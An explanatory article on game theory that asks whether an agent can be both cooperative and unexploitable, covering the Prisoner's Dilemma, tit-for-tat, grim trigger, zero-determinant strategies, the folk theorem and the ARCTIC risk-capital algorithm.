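# Whether an agent can be both cooperative and unexploitable

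## What it means to be cooperative and to be unexploitable

Game theory studies situations in which the result of one side's choice depends on what another side chooses. In many of these situations, two sides could both gain by cooperating, but each would gain more by exploiting a cooperative partner. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) gives the example of two charitable funds that each have $10,000 to spend. Both value a dollar spent against global warming at 2 units, whichever fund spends it, and each values a dollar spent on cleaning its own town's streets at 3. If both give to the climate, each gets 40,000 units of value. If both clean streets, each gets 30,000. But if one cleans its streets while the other gives to the climate, the first gets 50,000 and the second gets 20,000.

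An agent (a person, a firm, an animal or a program) that cooperates readily does well among its own kind and badly among cheats. An agent that always protects itself has the opposite record. Game theorists and biologists have long asked whether one strategy (a complete rule for how to act) can do well with both cooperators and cheats. People who build software to act on someone's behalf now ask this too. *Cooperative Agents*, a unit of an online course by the Cooperative AI Foundation, says that how to define a cooperative agent formally is an open research question. It adds that most people and companies would probably prefer an assistant that protects their interests to one that always puts the common good first.

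### The Prisoner's Dilemma and the security value

The standard model of the problem is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* gives the usual names for the four payoffs. A lone defector gets the temptation T (5 here), two cooperators each get the reward R (3), two defectors each get the punishment P (1), and a lone cooperator gets the sucker's payoff S (0). Defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does, since 5 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. So two players who reason correctly end up with 1 apiece when they could have had 3 by cooperating.

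*Conditional cooperation with longer memory* (Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues, 2024) gives two conditions for a game to be a dilemma of this type: T > R > P > S and 2R > T + S. The second condition (6 > 5) means that players who take turns exploiting each other average 2.5 each per round, less than the 3 they would get from steady cooperation.

A player's security value, or maximin value, is the highest average payoff it can guarantee itself whatever the other player does. A player that cooperates with probability p earns 1 − p on average against a defector and 5 − 2p against a cooperator. The defector is always the worse case, and 1 − p is largest at p = 0, so the security value is 1 and only constant defection guarantees it.

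### Three senses of "unexploitable"

A cautious agent might first require that its average payoff never fall below its security value, whoever it faces. Roman, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Accumulating Risk Capital Through Investing in Cooperation*, call a strategy safe if it meets this standard, and epsilon-safe if it falls short by at most a stated amount, epsilon. Powers and Shoham's criteria for learning algorithms likewise require that the payoff at least approach the security value against any opponent outside a chosen target class.

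A floor on an agent's own payoff doesn't limit what the other player earns. An agent could tolerate a defection every second round, as long as the other player cooperates in the rounds between, and defect for good if the other player breaks this pattern. The agent would keep its floor, but an opponent who alternates would average 4 while the agent averaged 1.5, and few people would call that agent unexploited.

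Parity means that the agent's long-run average payoff is never lower than its opponent's. Murase and Baek (2020), in *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity*, call a strategy with this guarantee a rival. Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2013), in *When is tit-for-tat unbeatable?*, compare total payoffs instead. They call a strategy "essentially unbeatable" if no opponent, however patient and well informed, can ever get further ahead than the largest payoff gap possible in one round. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that gap is 5.

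The remaining sense, no reward for exploitation, means that the other player cannot earn more than the cooperative or fair payoff by deviating, though the agent may still lose something. Murase and Baek build this into their definition of a partner strategy. Two copies of a partner each earn R, and if an opponent's defections push the partner below R, the opponent must also end up below R.

*Balancing Adaptability and Non-exploitability in Repeated Games* (DiGiovanni and Tewari, 2021) defines non-exploitability for games with several possible ways to split the gains. An algorithm is non-exploitable only if an opponent who holds out for an unfair split cannot average more than its fair share. The paper's example is Chicken, in which each player can yield or insist. If both yield, they get 0.5 each, and if both insist, they get nothing. If one insists and the other yields, the first gets 1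 and the second 0.25. An agent that adapts to any opponent will learn to yield to one who always insists, although taking turns would have earned each of them an average of 0.625. The yielding agent still earns its security value of 0.25, so guaranteeing that minimum does not prevent this kind of exploitation.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, parity is the strictest of these requirements. The two players' payoffs in any round add up to 6, 5 or 2. An agent that never averages less than its opponent gets at least half the total, so it averages at least 1, which is the payoff floor. Its opponent gets at most half, so at most 3, which leaves exploitation unrewarded. But an agent can leave exploitation unrewarded without meeting parity or the payoff floor. One example is an agent that answers cooperation with cooperation and forgives a random quarter of defections. A constant defector averages 2 against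 it, and an opponent that alternates between cooperating and defecting averages 2.875. Glynatsi and colleagues proved that no more complex pattern does better than simple ones like these against an agent that reacts only to the last move, so no opponent can average more than 3 by defecting. Against the constant defector, however, the forgiving agent averages only 0.75, which is less than its opponent gets and below the payoff floor.

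In other games, a player can do as well as its opponent and still get less than it could have guaranteed itself. In Chicken, for example, a player who answers insistence with insistence gets zero, as does the opponent, when it could have guaranteed itself 0.25.

Some authors define exploitation by behavior. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) describe a robust agent as one that stops cooperating once it has evidence that the other agent is uncooperative. The payoff such an agent can guarantee itself depends on how quickly it stops cooperating and how easily it starts again. In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, Glass (2026) studied a game in which players take turns dividing a sum of money. Glass counts a player as exploited if it shares with someone who takes everything in return. An exploited player in this game fails two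 of the standards, because it earns less than its exploiter and less than it could have guaranteed itself by always taking everything.

### Two senses of "cooperative"

The easier sense to check is full cooperation in self-play, meaning that when a strategy meets a copy of itself, both cooperate throughout and each earns 3 per round. Glass calls this self-cooperation, and Powers and Shoham also made near-optimal self-play one of their criteria. The test is narrow, because a program can pass it and still defect against every other program, including cooperative ones. Conitzer and Oesterheld discuss one such program, which cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise.

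In the broader sense, a cooperative agent cooperates with any partner willing to cooperate. A workable definition of "willing" is never being the first to defect, a property that Glynatsi and colleagues call being nice. Two nice players always cooperate fully with each other. The definition is slightly too strict, since it excludes a player who defects once to see how its partner responds and cooperates from then on.

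### Why one blind move forces a choice

Suppose now that two players meet once and know nothing about each other. A strategy then comes down to a single number, the probability p of cooperating. When the agent meets a copy of itself, both cooperate with probability p², only the agent defects with probability p(1 − p), and both defect with probability (1 − p)². The fourth case, in which only the agent cooperates, pays nothing. The agent's average payoff is

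3p² + 5p(1 − p) + (1 − p)² = 1 + 3p − p².

An agent that cooperates with probability p averages 1 − p against a defector. As p rises, its payoff against a copy of itself grows at the rate 3 − 2p, which is always at least 1, while its payoff against a defector falls at the rate 1. Since the agent can adjust only p, it can't raise its payoff against its copy without lowering its payoff against a defector. At p = 0.5 it earns 2.25 against its copy and 0.5 against a defector. If it always cooperates, it earns 3 and 0 respectively, and if it always defects, it earns 1 against each.

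The trade-off is most favourable when p, the probability of cooperating, is near zero. An agent that cooperates one time in ten gives up 0.1 of its guaranteed payoff and gains 0.29 in self-play. In Roman and colleagues' terms, an epsilon-safe agent can raise p to at most epsilon.

The agent fails the parity standard whenever p is above zero, because a defector earns 1 + 4p, which is 5p more than the agent earns. It meets the incentive standard up to p = 0.5, because at or below that value the defector earns no more than 3, the payoff of mutual cooperation. At p = 1, where self-play is fully cooperative, the defector earns 5, and the agent is exploitable in all three senses.

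### What changes when the agent can observe something

The proof depends on the agent having to use the same p against its copy and against the defector. If it can observe any difference between them, it can cooperate with its copy and defect against the defector. Conditioning information is anything an agent can observe about the other player and base its choice on. It may be the other player's past moves, its source code, its reputation among third parties, or what a learning algorithm picks up during play.

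Past moves are the most familiar kind, and they become available when the same two players repeat the game. Four simple strategies serve as reference points. Two of them, always cooperate and always defect, ignore the past. Grim trigger cooperates until either player defects, then defects forever. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round, then copies the other player's previous move. The table shows which standards each strategy meets when nobody makes mistakes and payoffs are averaged over an unlimited number of rounds.

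| Strategy | Full cooperation in self-play | Cooperates with any willing partner | Payoff floor | Parity | No reward for exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Always defect | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Grim trigger | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tit-for-tat | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Grim trigger can be betrayed only once. It earns 0 in that round, one point less than its security value, and at least 1 in every later round. Tit-for-tat can be betrayed many times, but before each new betrayal the opponent must cooperate in a round when tit-for-tat defects, which erases the 5-point lead from the previous betrayal. Duersch and colleagues proved a general version of this result: in every symmetric game with two moves per player, no opponent can ever lead tit-for-tat by more than the largest payoff gap possible in one round. Both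 strategies work because future punishment outweighs present gain, which is the idea behind the folk theorem in game theory.

Tit-for-tat and grim trigger differ in how they treat a player who defects in the first round and cooperates from then on. Tit-for-tat cooperates again from the third round on, while grim trigger defects in every round after the first and scores 5 each time.

### Why the literature seems to disagree

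Two rows of that table have a yes in every column, yet Roman and colleagues call the trade-off between safety and cooperation unavoidable, and write that perfect safety "would require only defection". The disagreement comes mostly from the definitions. They define perfect safety as a payoff floor with epsilon set to zero, and they count the opening rounds. Tit-for-tat fails this test because it can lose a point on its first move and never recover it. It passes if the test uses the average payoff over an unlimited number of rounds, where one lost point makes no difference. Roman and colleagues also find that the trade-off weakens as the interaction gets longer, and that accepting a small amount of risk is enough to reach nearly full cooperation.

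Murase and Baek work with parity and long-run averages. They use the term "friendly rival" for a strategy that is both a partner and a rival, and they accept tit-for-tat and grim trigger as examples if every player carries out the move it intends. If players occasionally make the wrong move by accident, no strategy that remembers only one round, including tit-for-tat, is a friendly rival (Murase and Baek, 2023, *Grouping promotes both partnership and rivalry with long memory in direct reciprocity*). After one such mistake, two tit-for-tat players start to punish each other in turn.

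## Repeated play: how the threat of punishment protects cooperation

Suppose for now that each player always carries out the move it intends, and that both see every past move. Suppose also that neither knows which round will be the last, since a known last round undermines the threat of punishment. A player tempted to defect must then weigh the gain from one round against its payoffs in all the rounds that follow.

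### How patient the players must be

Economists measure patience with a discount factor, δ, a number between 0 and 1. A payoff one round from now counts δ times as much as the same payoff now, one two rounds from now counts δ² times as much, and so on. δ can also be the chance that the game continues after each round. The game then lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average, which is two rounds at δ = 1/2 and ten at δ = 0.9. Multiplying a discounted total by 1 − δ turns it into an average per round.

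Against grim trigger, a player who always cooperates averages 3. A player who defects gets 5 once and at most 1 in each later round, because grim trigger then defects forever. Its average is at most 5(1 − δ) + δ, or 5 − 4δ, which is no more than 3 if δ is at least 1/2. For other payoffs, the threshold is (T − R)/(T − P). No other strategy can sustain steady cooperation from less patient players, because a player can always get at least 1 a round by defecting, and grim trigger already limits a defector to 1 a round after its first defection.

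Tit-for-tat punishes more mildly, because a defector can restore cooperation by cooperating once. Its next move depends only on the opponent's last one, so an opponent has three plans worth comparing. Constant cooperation averages 3 and constant defection 5 − 4δ, as before. The third plan, alternating between defection and cooperation, earns 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, which averages 5/(1 + δ). Alternating earns no more than constant cooperation if δ is at least 2/3, or (T − R)/(R − S) in general. At δ = 0.6, grim trigger deters defection but tit-for-tat does not, because alternating averages 3.13.

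The punisher must also want to carry out the threat. Suppose two players use tit-for-tat and one of them defects once. If the other retaliates, the two take turns defecting, and the retaliator averages 5/(1 + δ). If it ignores the defection, both go back to cooperating and it averages 3, which is more whenever δ is above 2/3. So the patience that makes tit-for-tat's threat effective also gives a player reason not to carry it out against another tit-for-tat player. Grim trigger avoids this problem, because the best reply to a player who will defect forever is to defect as well.

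### What the folk theorem establishes

A pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium if neither player can gain by changing strategy while the other keeps its own. In a perfect equilibrium, this also holds after every possible sequence of moves, including those that contain a betrayal. For patient players, two grim triggers form a perfect equilibrium, while two copies of tit-for-tat form only a Nash equilibrium.

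The folk theorem describes which average payoffs such equilibria can produce. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) gives the theorem's classical form for an infinitely repeated game. Any payoffs can arise in a Nash equilibrium if the players are patient enough, they can reach those payoffs by mixing or alternating between outcomes of the single game, and each player gets more than the lowest payoff to which the others can hold it. In a two-player game, that lowest payoff is the player's security value. The proof uses a threat like grim trigger's, in which the others hold anyone who departs from the agreed pattern to that lowest payoff forever.

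That threat may not be credible, since punishing can hurt the punisher. James Friedman's 1971 version solves this with a milder threat, in which the players respond to any departure by switching permanently to an equilibrium of the single game. This yields a perfect equilibrium, but only for payoffs that every player prefers to those of the single-game equilibrium. The restriction makes no difference in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because mutual defection gives each player its security value of 1.

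In other games it does matter. Fudenberg and Maskin give an example in which the punisher loses 2 a round while its victim gets 0. The punisher would rather stop, so it must face a longer punishment if it does, and whoever imposes that punishment must face an even longer one for stopping. If players discount the future, this escalation eventually fails, because distant rounds count for too little. With two players, the solution is that after a departure each player holds the other's payoff down for a fixed number of rounds, and then both return to the agreed pattern. Any departure during the punishment restarts it, so both players do best to complete it.

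With three or more players, the group must also be able to reward those who carry out a punishment, so the players' payoffs must be able to vary separately. Fudenberg and Maskin describe a three-player game in which everyone always gets the same payoff. Two players could hold the third player's payoff to zero, but they would get zero themselves. No perfect equilibrium of the repeated game gives the players an average payoff below 1/4.

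The theorem shows that cooperative equilibria exist, but also that many bad ones do. Constant mutual defection is an equilibrium at any level of patience. The lopsided pattern from the previous section, in which one player always cooperates and the other defects every second round, is also an equilibrium if both players threaten to defect forever after any deviation and δ is about 0.85 or more. The player who always cooperates does badly, but would get even less by deviating.

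Repetition also doesn't raise the payoff that a player can guarantee itself. An opponent who always defects holds every strategy to at most 1 a round. Two players can end up with 1 a round even when each follows a strategy from some cooperative equilibrium. If one plays grim trigger and the other expects the lopsided pattern in its own favour, the first planned defection sets off permanent defection by both. An agent that doesn't know whom it will meet therefore needs a strategy whose guarantees hold against every opponent.

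### The most that tit-for-tat can lose

Tit-for-tat has such guarantees. An opponent that has defected alone can't do so again until tit-for-tat has defected alone and closed the gap in points, so tit-for-tat is never more than T − S = 5 points behind. It is never ahead either, because each time it defects alone, it only closes a gap the opponent opened earlier.

The same pairing of rounds puts a lower bound on tit-for-tat's payoff. Compared with a steady 1 point per round, tit-for-tat gains 2 points when both players cooperate, gains 4 when it defects alone, and loses 1 when it cooperates alone. Every betrayal except possibly the last is matched by a round in which tit-for-tat defected alone, and each such pair leaves it 3 points ahead. Only an unmatched betrayal can put its total below the steady 1 per round, and then by at most P − S = 1 point. Over 1,000 rounds, tit-for-tat therefore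 averages at most 0.005 points per round less than its opponent and at most 0.001 less than its security value.

The bound on the gap holds in any Prisoner's Dilemma, but the floor requires that T + S be at least 2P. If the payoffs were T = 5, R = 4, P = 3 and S = 0, an opponent who alternated between defecting and cooperating would hold tit-for-tat to an average of 2.5 a round, while a player who always defected would be guaranteed at least 3.

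Both shortfalls vanish only if early rounds count no more than later ones. At δ = 0.9, a constant defector averages 1.4 against tit-for-tat, which averages 0.9. Dimou and McAvoy (2025), in *Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games*, proved that a player in the Prisoner's Dilemma can force the two payoffs to be equal only when there is no discounting. A player can still guarantee doing at least as well as the opponent by always defecting, but that gives up cooperation.

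### Partners and rivals with one round of memory

Tit-for-tat is both a partner and a rival, but many strategies are only one of these. *Partners or rivals?* (Hilbe, Traulsen and Sigmund, 2015) identifies the partners and the rivals, which it calls "competitive", among strategies that remember one round. Apart from its opening move, such a strategy consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible result of the previous round. Here, p(CD) is the probability that the agent cooperates after it cooperated and the other player defected. The other three, p(CC), p(DC) and p(DD), also list the agent's move first.

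Akin (2012), in *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, calls a strategy "good" if it starts by cooperating, never breaks off mutual cooperation, and lets an opponent average R or more only when both players average exactly R. This is the partner property. His proof uses the fact that an agent cannot stop cooperating twice without starting again in between. Over a long game, it therefore stops as often as it restarts, give or take one. If f(CD) is the share of rounds that end in CD, and so on, then for an agent with p(CC) = 1,

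f(CD) × (1 − p(CD)) = f(DC) × p(DC) + f(DD) × p(DD).

The left side is the rate at which the agent stops cooperating, and the right side is the rate at which it starts again. Compared with a steady 3, the opponent gains 2 in each CD round, loses 3 in each DC round and loses 2 in each DD round. Using the equation to replace f(CD) shows that every departure from full cooperation leaves the opponent below 3 exactly when

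(2/3) × p(DC) < 1 − p(CD) and p(DD) < 1 − p(CD).

The right side of each condition, 1 − p(CD), is the probability that the agent punishes a betrayal. The left sides measure how readily it resumes cooperation, so an agent that forgives more quickly must punish more reliably. A version of tit-for-tat that overlooks a random share of defections is a partner as long as that share is below one third. For other payoffs, the multipliers of p(DC) and p(DD) are (T − R)/(R − S) and (T − R)/(R − P).

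When one of the conditions holds only as an equality, the opponent doesn't gain by defecting, but the agent can lose a great deal. Win-stay, lose-shift, for example, repeats its last move after earning 5 or 3 and changes it after earning 1 or 0. Against a constant defector, it alternates between cooperating and defecting and averages 0.5 per round. The defector averages exactly 3, as much as it would have earned by cooperating, so it has no reason to stop. Two copies of win-stay, lose-shift form a Nash equilibrium, so a strategy can be in equilibrium with itself and still be poorly protected against a defector.

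Akin also shows that two test opponents are enough to identify any strategy that keeps up mutual cooperation and sometimes punishes betrayal but fails the partner conditions. One opponent always defects, and the other defects only after a round of mutual cooperation. At least one of them will average 3 or more while the agent averages less than 3.

The equation for stopping and restarting also gives the conditions for a rival. The opponent moves ahead by 5 in each CD round and falls behind by 5 in each DC round, so a rival must keep f(CD) from exceeding f(DC). An agent that keeps up mutual cooperation does this against every opponent when p(DD) = 0, p(CD) is below 1, and p(CD) + p(DC) is at most 1. A strategy that meets these conditions and opens with cooperation also meets both partner conditions, so it is a friendly rival. Grim trigger and tit-for-tat are both examples. These strategies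 never leave mutual defection on their own, which becomes a serious problem once players make mistakes.

| Strategy | p(CC) | p(CD) | p(DC) | p(DD) | Partner | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | No | No |
| Always defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No | Yes |
| Grim trigger | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| Tit-for-tat, forgiving a quarter of defections | 1 | 1/4 | 1 | 1/4 | Yes | No |
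| Win-stay, lose-shift | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | No | No |

These results assume that the players move at the same time. Sun, Su and Wang (2025), in *Direct reciprocity in asynchronous interactions*, studied players who move in turn, where each can give up some payoff to give the other a larger benefit. If the benefit never changes, the equilibrium conditions have the same form as Akin's. If defection instead damages the players' surroundings, later cooperation brings a smaller benefit. Once that loss exceeds the payoff given up by cooperating, nobody gains by defecting, even against a player who never punishes, because the damage itself acts as the punishment.

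### Zero-determinant strategies

In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson showed that a player who remembers only the previous round can force a fixed linear relation between the two players' average payoffs, whatever the opponent does. They called strategies that do this zero-determinant strategies. Tit-for-tat is one of them, and it forces the two averages to be equal.

A player might want its surplus over the mutual-defection payoff of 1 to be three times the opponent's. After each round, it can calculate a score equal to three times the opponent's surplus in that round minus its own. The score is 4 after mutual cooperation (3 × 2 − 2), 13 if only the opponent defects, −7 if only the player defects, and 0 after mutual defection. The target relation holds if the scores average zero.

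The player achieves this by changing its move with a probability proportional to the size of the last score. It stops cooperating with probability 4/13 after mutual cooperation, and always stops after a betrayal. It resumes cooperating with probability 7/13 after defecting alone, and never after mutual defection. The score is positive whenever the player cooperates and negative or zero whenever it defects. Since the player stops cooperating as often as it resumes, the positive and negative scores cancel out in the long run.

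This strategy is extortionate. An opponent who always cooperates averages 1.91 against it, while the extortionate player averages 3.73. Their surpluses over 1 are 0.91 and 2.73, which are in the required ratio. An opponent who always defects gets only 1, so an opponent who cares only about its own payoff does best to always cooperate, despite the unequal split.

A generous zero-determinant strategy instead ties both players' payoffs to the mutual-cooperation payoff of 3. Suppose the generous player's average must always fall short of 3 by twice as much as the opponent's. The same method gives p(CC) = 1, p(CD) = 1/8, p(DC) = 1 and p(DD) = 1/4. Against this strategy, a constant defector averages 1.89 and the generous player 0.78, so they fall short by 1.11 and 2.22. The opponent can't lower the generous player's payoff without lowering its own, though it loses only half as much.

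| Opponent | Extortionate player gets | Its opponent gets | Generous player gets | Its opponent gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3.73 | 1.91 | 3 | 3 |
| Always defect | 1 | 1 | 0.78 | 1.89 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Extortionate | 1 | 1 | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| Generous | 2.2 | 1.4 | 3 | 3 |

The extortionate player is a rival and keeps its payoff floor, but it can't cooperate with a copy of itself. The generous player is a partner, but it has neither parity nor the floor. Controlling the relation between the payoffs therefore doesn't remove the trade-off by itself, though tit-for-tat escapes it by forcing the two payoffs to be equal.

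A player can also fix the opponent's average payoff. With p(CC) = 1, p(CD) = 1/3, p(DC) = 1 and p(DD) = 2/3, both of Akin's conditions become equalities, and every opponent averages exactly 3. But the opponent then has no reason to cooperate, and the player averages only 0.5 against one who always defects.

Until recently, it was unclear how much of this control a player keeps when future rounds count for less. Dimou and McAvoy determined exactly which relations a player can force in a discounted game, and how patient the players must be. The player needs one way of acting that keeps the expected score at zero or above against every reply, another that keeps it at zero or below, and enough rounds to correct early imbalances. With the payoffs used here, their formula gives a minimum δ of 9/13 for a ratio of three to one, which corresponds to an average game of 3.25 rounds. A ratio of two to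 one needs 7/9, or 4.5 rounds. The minimum is the same for extortionate and generous strategies with the same ratio, and it approaches 1 as the ratio approaches one to one.

They also proved that a longer memory gives a player no more control of this kind. If some strategy, however complex, can force a given relation in expectation, then so can one that uses only the opponent's last move and the player's own probability of cooperating in that round.

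### Why extortion does badly in evolving populations

Extortion works against opponents who give in. In an evolving population, strategies that earn more become more common, so successful extortionate players increasingly meet each other, and then each earns only 1.

The payoffs in the table above show how a more cooperative strategy can displace extortion. Suppose one generous player joins a population of extortionate players, making N players in all, and everyone plays everyone else. The generous player averages 1.4. Each extortionate player earns 2.2 against the generous player and 1 against each of the others, an average of 1 + 1.2/(N − 1). This is more than 1.4 only if N is below 4, so in any population larger than four the generous player does better and its strategy tends to spread. If a lone extortionate player instead joins a large generous population, it averages 2.2 while the generous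 players average nearly 3, so extortion does not spread.

Murase and Baek describe the same pattern more generally, with rival strategies resisting replacement in small populations and partner strategies resisting it in large ones. In a population of two, a player who does better than the opponent is the most successful player. In a large population, success depends on a player's average payoff against everyone, and beating one opponent lowers that average if it leaves both with a low payoff.

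Computer tournaments also reward high average scores. In the 1980s the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited researchers to submit programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, and tit-for-tat won both of his tournaments. It can never outscore its opponent in a match, but it did well overall because it reached high joint payoffs with many opponents.

A much larger set of tournaments supports the case against extortion but is less favourable to tit-for-tat. *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies* (Glynatsi, Knight and Harper, 2024) reports 45,600 tournaments with random selections from 195 strategies, ranked by average score. Zero-determinant strategies typically did badly, but earlier winners such as tit-for-tat were no longer among the best either, and no strategy did well in every setting. Axelrod had advised players not to envy an opponent's score and not to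 be too clever. In the newer tournaments, successful strategies tended to be slightly envious, were often complex, and could match their rate of cooperation to that of the population. In long games without noise, strategies still did better if they were never the first to defect.

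## One-shot and short encounters: what starting to cooperate costs

Tit-for-tat and grim trigger risk losing 1 point by cooperating in the first round, when there is no evidence yet about the other player. That loss hardly matters in a long game, but it averages a fifth of a point per round over five rounds, and in a single round it equals the whole security value.

### Why a perfectly safe player never goes first

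Suppose an agent accepts no expected loss, so its expected total over N rounds must be at least N points against any opponent. Against a constant defector, the agent scores 1 − p points on average in a round where it cooperates with probability p. Its expected total is N minus the sum of these probabilities, which equals N only if every one of them is zero. So the agent can never cooperate while the other player has only ever defected.

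Two such agents both defect in the first round. Each then has a record of one defection, so both defect again, and this continues to the end. Perfect observation of past moves doesn't help them, because one of them would have to cooperate first.

Only one of the two players has to take the initial risk, because a perfectly safe agent can still cooperate once the other player has. If the other player cooperates while the agent defects, the agent earns 5, 4 more than its floor, so it can then cooperate alone up to four times without falling below the floor. Against tit-for-tat, it could defect in round one and cooperate in round two while tit-for-tat retaliates. Both players would cooperate from round three on.

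Whether that risk is worth taking depends on the length of the game. Suppose the other player reciprocates a cooperative opening with probability q and otherwise always defects. If the other player reciprocates, each player can earn 3 points a round instead of 1. Allowing a few rounds for them to start cooperating consistently, the agent gains about 2N − 4 points over N rounds. Opening with cooperation therefore raises the agent's expected score if q(2N − 4) is greater than 1 − q. The game must last at least seven rounds for this to hold at q = 10%, and at least 52 at q = 1%.

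### How a small risk can grow into full cooperation

Roman and colleagues asked how much an agent can cooperate if it accepts a small expected loss, epsilon, over the whole game. They call this acceptable loss the agent's risk capital. Anything the agent earns above its security value adds to the capital, because losing those winnings would only bring the agent back to where it started.

The growth is easiest to follow if cooperation comes in degrees, so that a player can do a hundredth of a favour by giving up a hundredth of the points. Suppose the partner always matches the agent's degree of cooperation in the previous round, and the agent starts with 0.01 points of capital. In round one the agent cooperates at 1%, which uses up its capital. In round two it holds back while the partner cooperates at 1%. Full one-sided cooperation is worth 4 points to the player who receives it, so the agent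 now has 0.04. It can cooperate at 4% in round three, 16% in round five and 64% in round seven. From round ten on, both players cooperate fully. An agent that started with a quarter as much capital would reach full cooperation only two rounds later.

Compared with full cooperation from the start, the agent in this example gives up about 16 points, whether the game lasts 20 rounds or 20,000. Roman and colleagues prove a general version. Let d be the most that the agent can gain per unit of its own cooperation in the previous round. The cooperation it can afford then grows each round by a factor of at most

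Φ = (1 + √(1 + 4C))/2, where C = d/(P − S).

In the example, d is 4 and P − S is 1, so Φ is about 2.56. The actual growth averages a factor of 2 per round, because the formula doesn't subtract capital that the agent has already spent. Either way the growth is exponential, so the delay depends on the logarithm of 1/epsilon and the total loss stops growing with the length of the game.

This result depends on a partner who responds to small degrees of cooperation. Roman and colleagues assume that the partner can see the agent's intended probability of cooperating. A partner who sees only whole moves and waits for the agent to cooperate first looks exactly like a constant defector until the agent does. During that time, the agent's probabilities of cooperating can't add up to more than its capital, so an agent with 0.01 points has at most a 1% chance of ever cooperating first, however long the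 game. It must either find a way to cooperate by small degrees or risk the full point.

### The ARCTIC algorithm

Roman and colleagues turned the idea into an algorithm called ARCTIC, short for Accumulating Risk Capital Through Investing in Cooperation. They tested it with payoffs of 1 for a lone defector, 0.75 for mutual cooperation, 0.25 for mutual defection and 0 for a lone cooperator.

1. It sets its risk capital to zero and its security value to 0.25.
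2. It forms a belief about the other player. With a weight equal to its capital, it assumes a conditional cooperator, who will cooperate in later rounds only if the agent cooperates now with at least some probability x. With the remaining weight, it assumes an adversary who will always do whatever hurts the agent most.
3. It plays the strategy with the highest expected payoff under that belief.
4. It adds to its capital the payoff that this strategy could expect against the other player's choice, minus 0.25. The capital can't exceed 1. It then returns to step 2.

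A round of mutual cooperation adds 0.5 to the agent's capital, and a betrayal subtracts 0.25. After a few betrayals, the agent puts most of its belief on the adversary and defects, much as tit-for-tat would, though an agent with plenty of capital may keep cooperating after a single defection.

Sam Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm developed this bookkeeping for zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. A player can safely gamble only the "gifts" it has received through its opponent's mistakes. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (2023) extends the method to players whose safe strategy is only approximately safe. Such a player measures its gifts against a slightly lower target, and its guarantee drops by the same amount.

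ARCTIC's guarantee is also slightly loose, because the algorithm can risk more than its capital. With many rounds left and the discount factor of 0.9 that Roman and colleagues used in their simulations, the future gains from a conditional cooperator are worth up to 6.75. The algorithm therefore favours cooperating once its capital reaches about 0.04, although it would lose 0.25 if betrayed. One betrayal can leave it about 0.2 below its floor for the whole game.

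For the main test, Roman and colleagues trained neural networks by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the rewards its actions bring. The networks then played 100 rounds, over which constant mutual defection would give each player 25 points and full cooperation 75. The table gives ARCTIC's score, with the other player's score in brackets.

| Other player | No starting capital | Starting capital of 1 |
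|---|---|---|
| Adversary | 24.82 (25.56) | 24.64 (26.06) |
| Copy of itself | 34.12 (34.12) | 45.35 (45.35) |
| Conditional cooperator | 57.84 (46.72) | 56.23 (50.46) |

ARCTIC's score stays very close to the floor of 25 against the adversary. A network trained only on the assumption that its opponent cooperates conditionally earned 9.89 against the same adversary. Starting with capital lowers ARCTIC's score by another 0.18 points against the adversary and raises it by 11.23 in self-play.

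Even so, self-play captures only about 41% of the possible gain over mutual defection. Without mistakes, two tit-for-tat players would score the full 75, and tit-for-tat would score 24.75 against a constant defector, so in this game tit-for-tat does far better in self-play at about the same risk. By the first-move argument, two copies of ARCTIC with no starting capital shouldn't cooperate at all. They probably start by accident, since networks trained this way choose their moves partly at random. In the simpler simulations, 5% of moves were random.

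Starting capital helped more in the Stag Hunt, a game in which cooperating is the best reply to a cooperator but risky against anyone else. It raised ARCTIC's self-play score from 27.02 to 73.36 out of 100, and lowered its score against an adversary from 24.85 to 24.60.

Roman and colleagues point out that the method protects the agent's security value but not its fair share. Suppose an opponent cooperates in two rounds out of every five while ARCTIC cooperates in every round. ARCTIC averages 0.3 a round and the opponent averages 0.9. Because 0.3 is above ARCTIC's security value of 0.25, ARCTIC keeps enough capital to continue. An opponent can keep this up indefinitely if it leaves ARCTIC just above its security value.

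How much an agent should risk to start cooperating also depends on what it already believes about the other player. Damer and Gini propose a method that computes a strategy from the agent's confidence in its prediction and the risk it will tolerate. *Safe Exploitative Play with Untrusted Type Beliefs* (2024) studies agents that mix a safe strategy with the best response to their belief. Giving the belief more weight increases both the gain if it is right and the loss if it is wrong. The paper also proves limits on how far any strategy can improve this trade-off in games that unfold over time. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) calculates the worst-case loss of each response from the game itself, so an error in the agent's model of its opponent can't make a response look safer than it is.

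### When both players know the last round

Cooperation is also difficult when both players know which round is the last. Nobody can punish a defection in that round, so both do best to defect. Nothing they do in the second-to-last round can change this, so they do best to defect there too. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to each earlier round, back to the first. If both players reason this way and each knows the other does, they defect in every round, even in a game of 1,000 rounds.

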